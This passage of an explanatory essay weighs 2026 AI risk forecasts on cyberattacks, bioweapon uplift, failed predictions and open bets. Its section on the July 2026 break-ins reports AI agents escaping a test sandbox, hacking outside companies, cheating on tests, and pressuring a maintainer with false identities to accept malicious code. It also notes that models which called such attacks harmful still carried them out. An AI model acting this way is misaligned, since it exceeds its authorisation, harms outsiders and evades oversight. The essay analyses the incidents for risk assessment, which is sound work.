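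Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic's main claim has therefore held up for exploitation, and the dismissals were too quick. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence against the warning, because Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave defenders a head start. The attackers behind the autumn's rise mostly used cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

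Official descriptions of the danger have become more concrete. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley, treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026. In December the NCSC went further, titling a post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

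### Biological weapons

Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, so that many more people could carry them out. That period ended in July 2026, and no publicly known biological attack has been traced to help from AI.

Biological attacks were already very rare, though, so most people would have expected three years without one anyway. Tests of what AI can do are more informative. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. AISI reported in December 2025 that beginners with AI were nearly five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult virology experiment.

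Carrying out such a plan is harder. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work with harmless materials to see whether AI helped them. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those tested.

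Amodei's forecast thus looks partly right about knowledge and unproven about practical ability. Some people have apparently tried to get such help. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Such filters may be preventing harm, but they work only on models that a company controls. In October AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

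### The break-ins of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, began when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment with restricted internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that several models took part, including one that OpenAI had not yet released. The models were trying to pass a test of their hacking skills and looked for information that would help them cheat.

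OpenAI also found that the agents had compromised accounts at four other companies. According to Aaj News' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*, OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes how agents got into OpenAI's own systems in two separate incidents two days before the disclosure. The known harm is unauthorised access, exposed information and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. There are no reports of physical injuries.

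AISI's incident came to light a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

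AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from confinement. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. These conditions are unlike those the public encounters, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

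AISI could not at first tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. It replayed the scenario and reported in October that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So ignorance does not adequately excuse the attacks, and a model's answers about right and wrong are a poor predictor of what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

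The argument for extinction risk depends on three claims: that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, that people will be unable to stop them, and that the systems will be capable of killing everyone. The July incidents are strong evidence for the first. Both developers had trained their models to behave, and nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. The evidence on the second is mixed. OpenAI noticed far too late, but Hugging Face contained the attack, a reviewer caught the malicious code, and AISI ended its exercise within an hour of discovering the problem. Neither incident provides evidence about whether AI systems could kill everyone.

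The agents were also doing a hacking task that people had given them. This makes the incidents less like a machine turning on humanity, though people who fear extinction have long argued that a harmless goal could lead a capable system to do harm. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, found it more worrying that OpenAI's models had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. He compared them to a boy who cheats in every class instead of only in computer class.

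### Predictions that failed

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would obviously read scans better than they did. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing essentially all code within a year. In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI was writing more than 80% of the company's own code, a large share but less than he had predicted.

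People who downplayed AI have made equally clear mistakes. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this.

Forecasts that give a probability can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3% on average, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025,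 so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84.

The same superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with the experts' 3%. Their wrong forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is only a weak reason to trust the lower figure less, because predicting a gold medal in mathematics has little in common with predicting human extinction.

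In these examples, people who warned about AI tended to expect its effects too soon, while people who dismissed the warnings underestimated how capable it would become. Hospitals, voters and programmers changed their habits more slowly than the technology improved. However, these are famous examples, not a fair sample of everything either side predicted.

### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecast | Made | When it can be judged | Evidence that would help |
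|---|---|---|---|
| AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet (Amodei) | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Tests on large simulated networks |
| Britain faces a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents (Richard Horne, head of the NCSC) | November 2026 | The "coming months" | The NCSC's count of incidents |
| Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear (Amodei) | May 2025 | By May 2030 | Employment data for young office workers |
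| The chance that AI kills all humans is more than 10% (Evan Hubinger of Anthropic) | September 2026 | September 2036 | Only indirect evidence |

Amodei's statement about the internet concerns what AI could do, so if no swarm has taken it over by September 2027, he could still say that AI was capable of it and that safeguards or a slowdown had prevented it. Evaluators could test the claim more fairly by releasing agents into an isolated copy of a large network that people are defending. Existing tests are a starting point. Epoch AI notes that Mythos completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in three out of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But a simulation of one organisation's network is far smaller than the internet, and success there would not prove that agents could keep control of computers whose owners were trying to remove them.

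Hubinger's forecast is almost impossible to score directly, because nobody would be left to record the result if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence against him. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance each to his figure of 10% for the decade and a sceptic's figure of 0.1%. If humanity survives until 2036, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%, because survival was very likely under either figure.

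Smaller predictions can test the two views sooner. People who think ordinary precautions will contain AI should expect fewer break-ins during 2027, because developers now know about the problem and are monitoring their agents more closely. Those who expect control to fail should expect break-ins to be more frequent, more damaging or harder to detect. Fewer reported incidents would support the first view only if outsiders had also checked that agents were not getting better at hiding break-ins.
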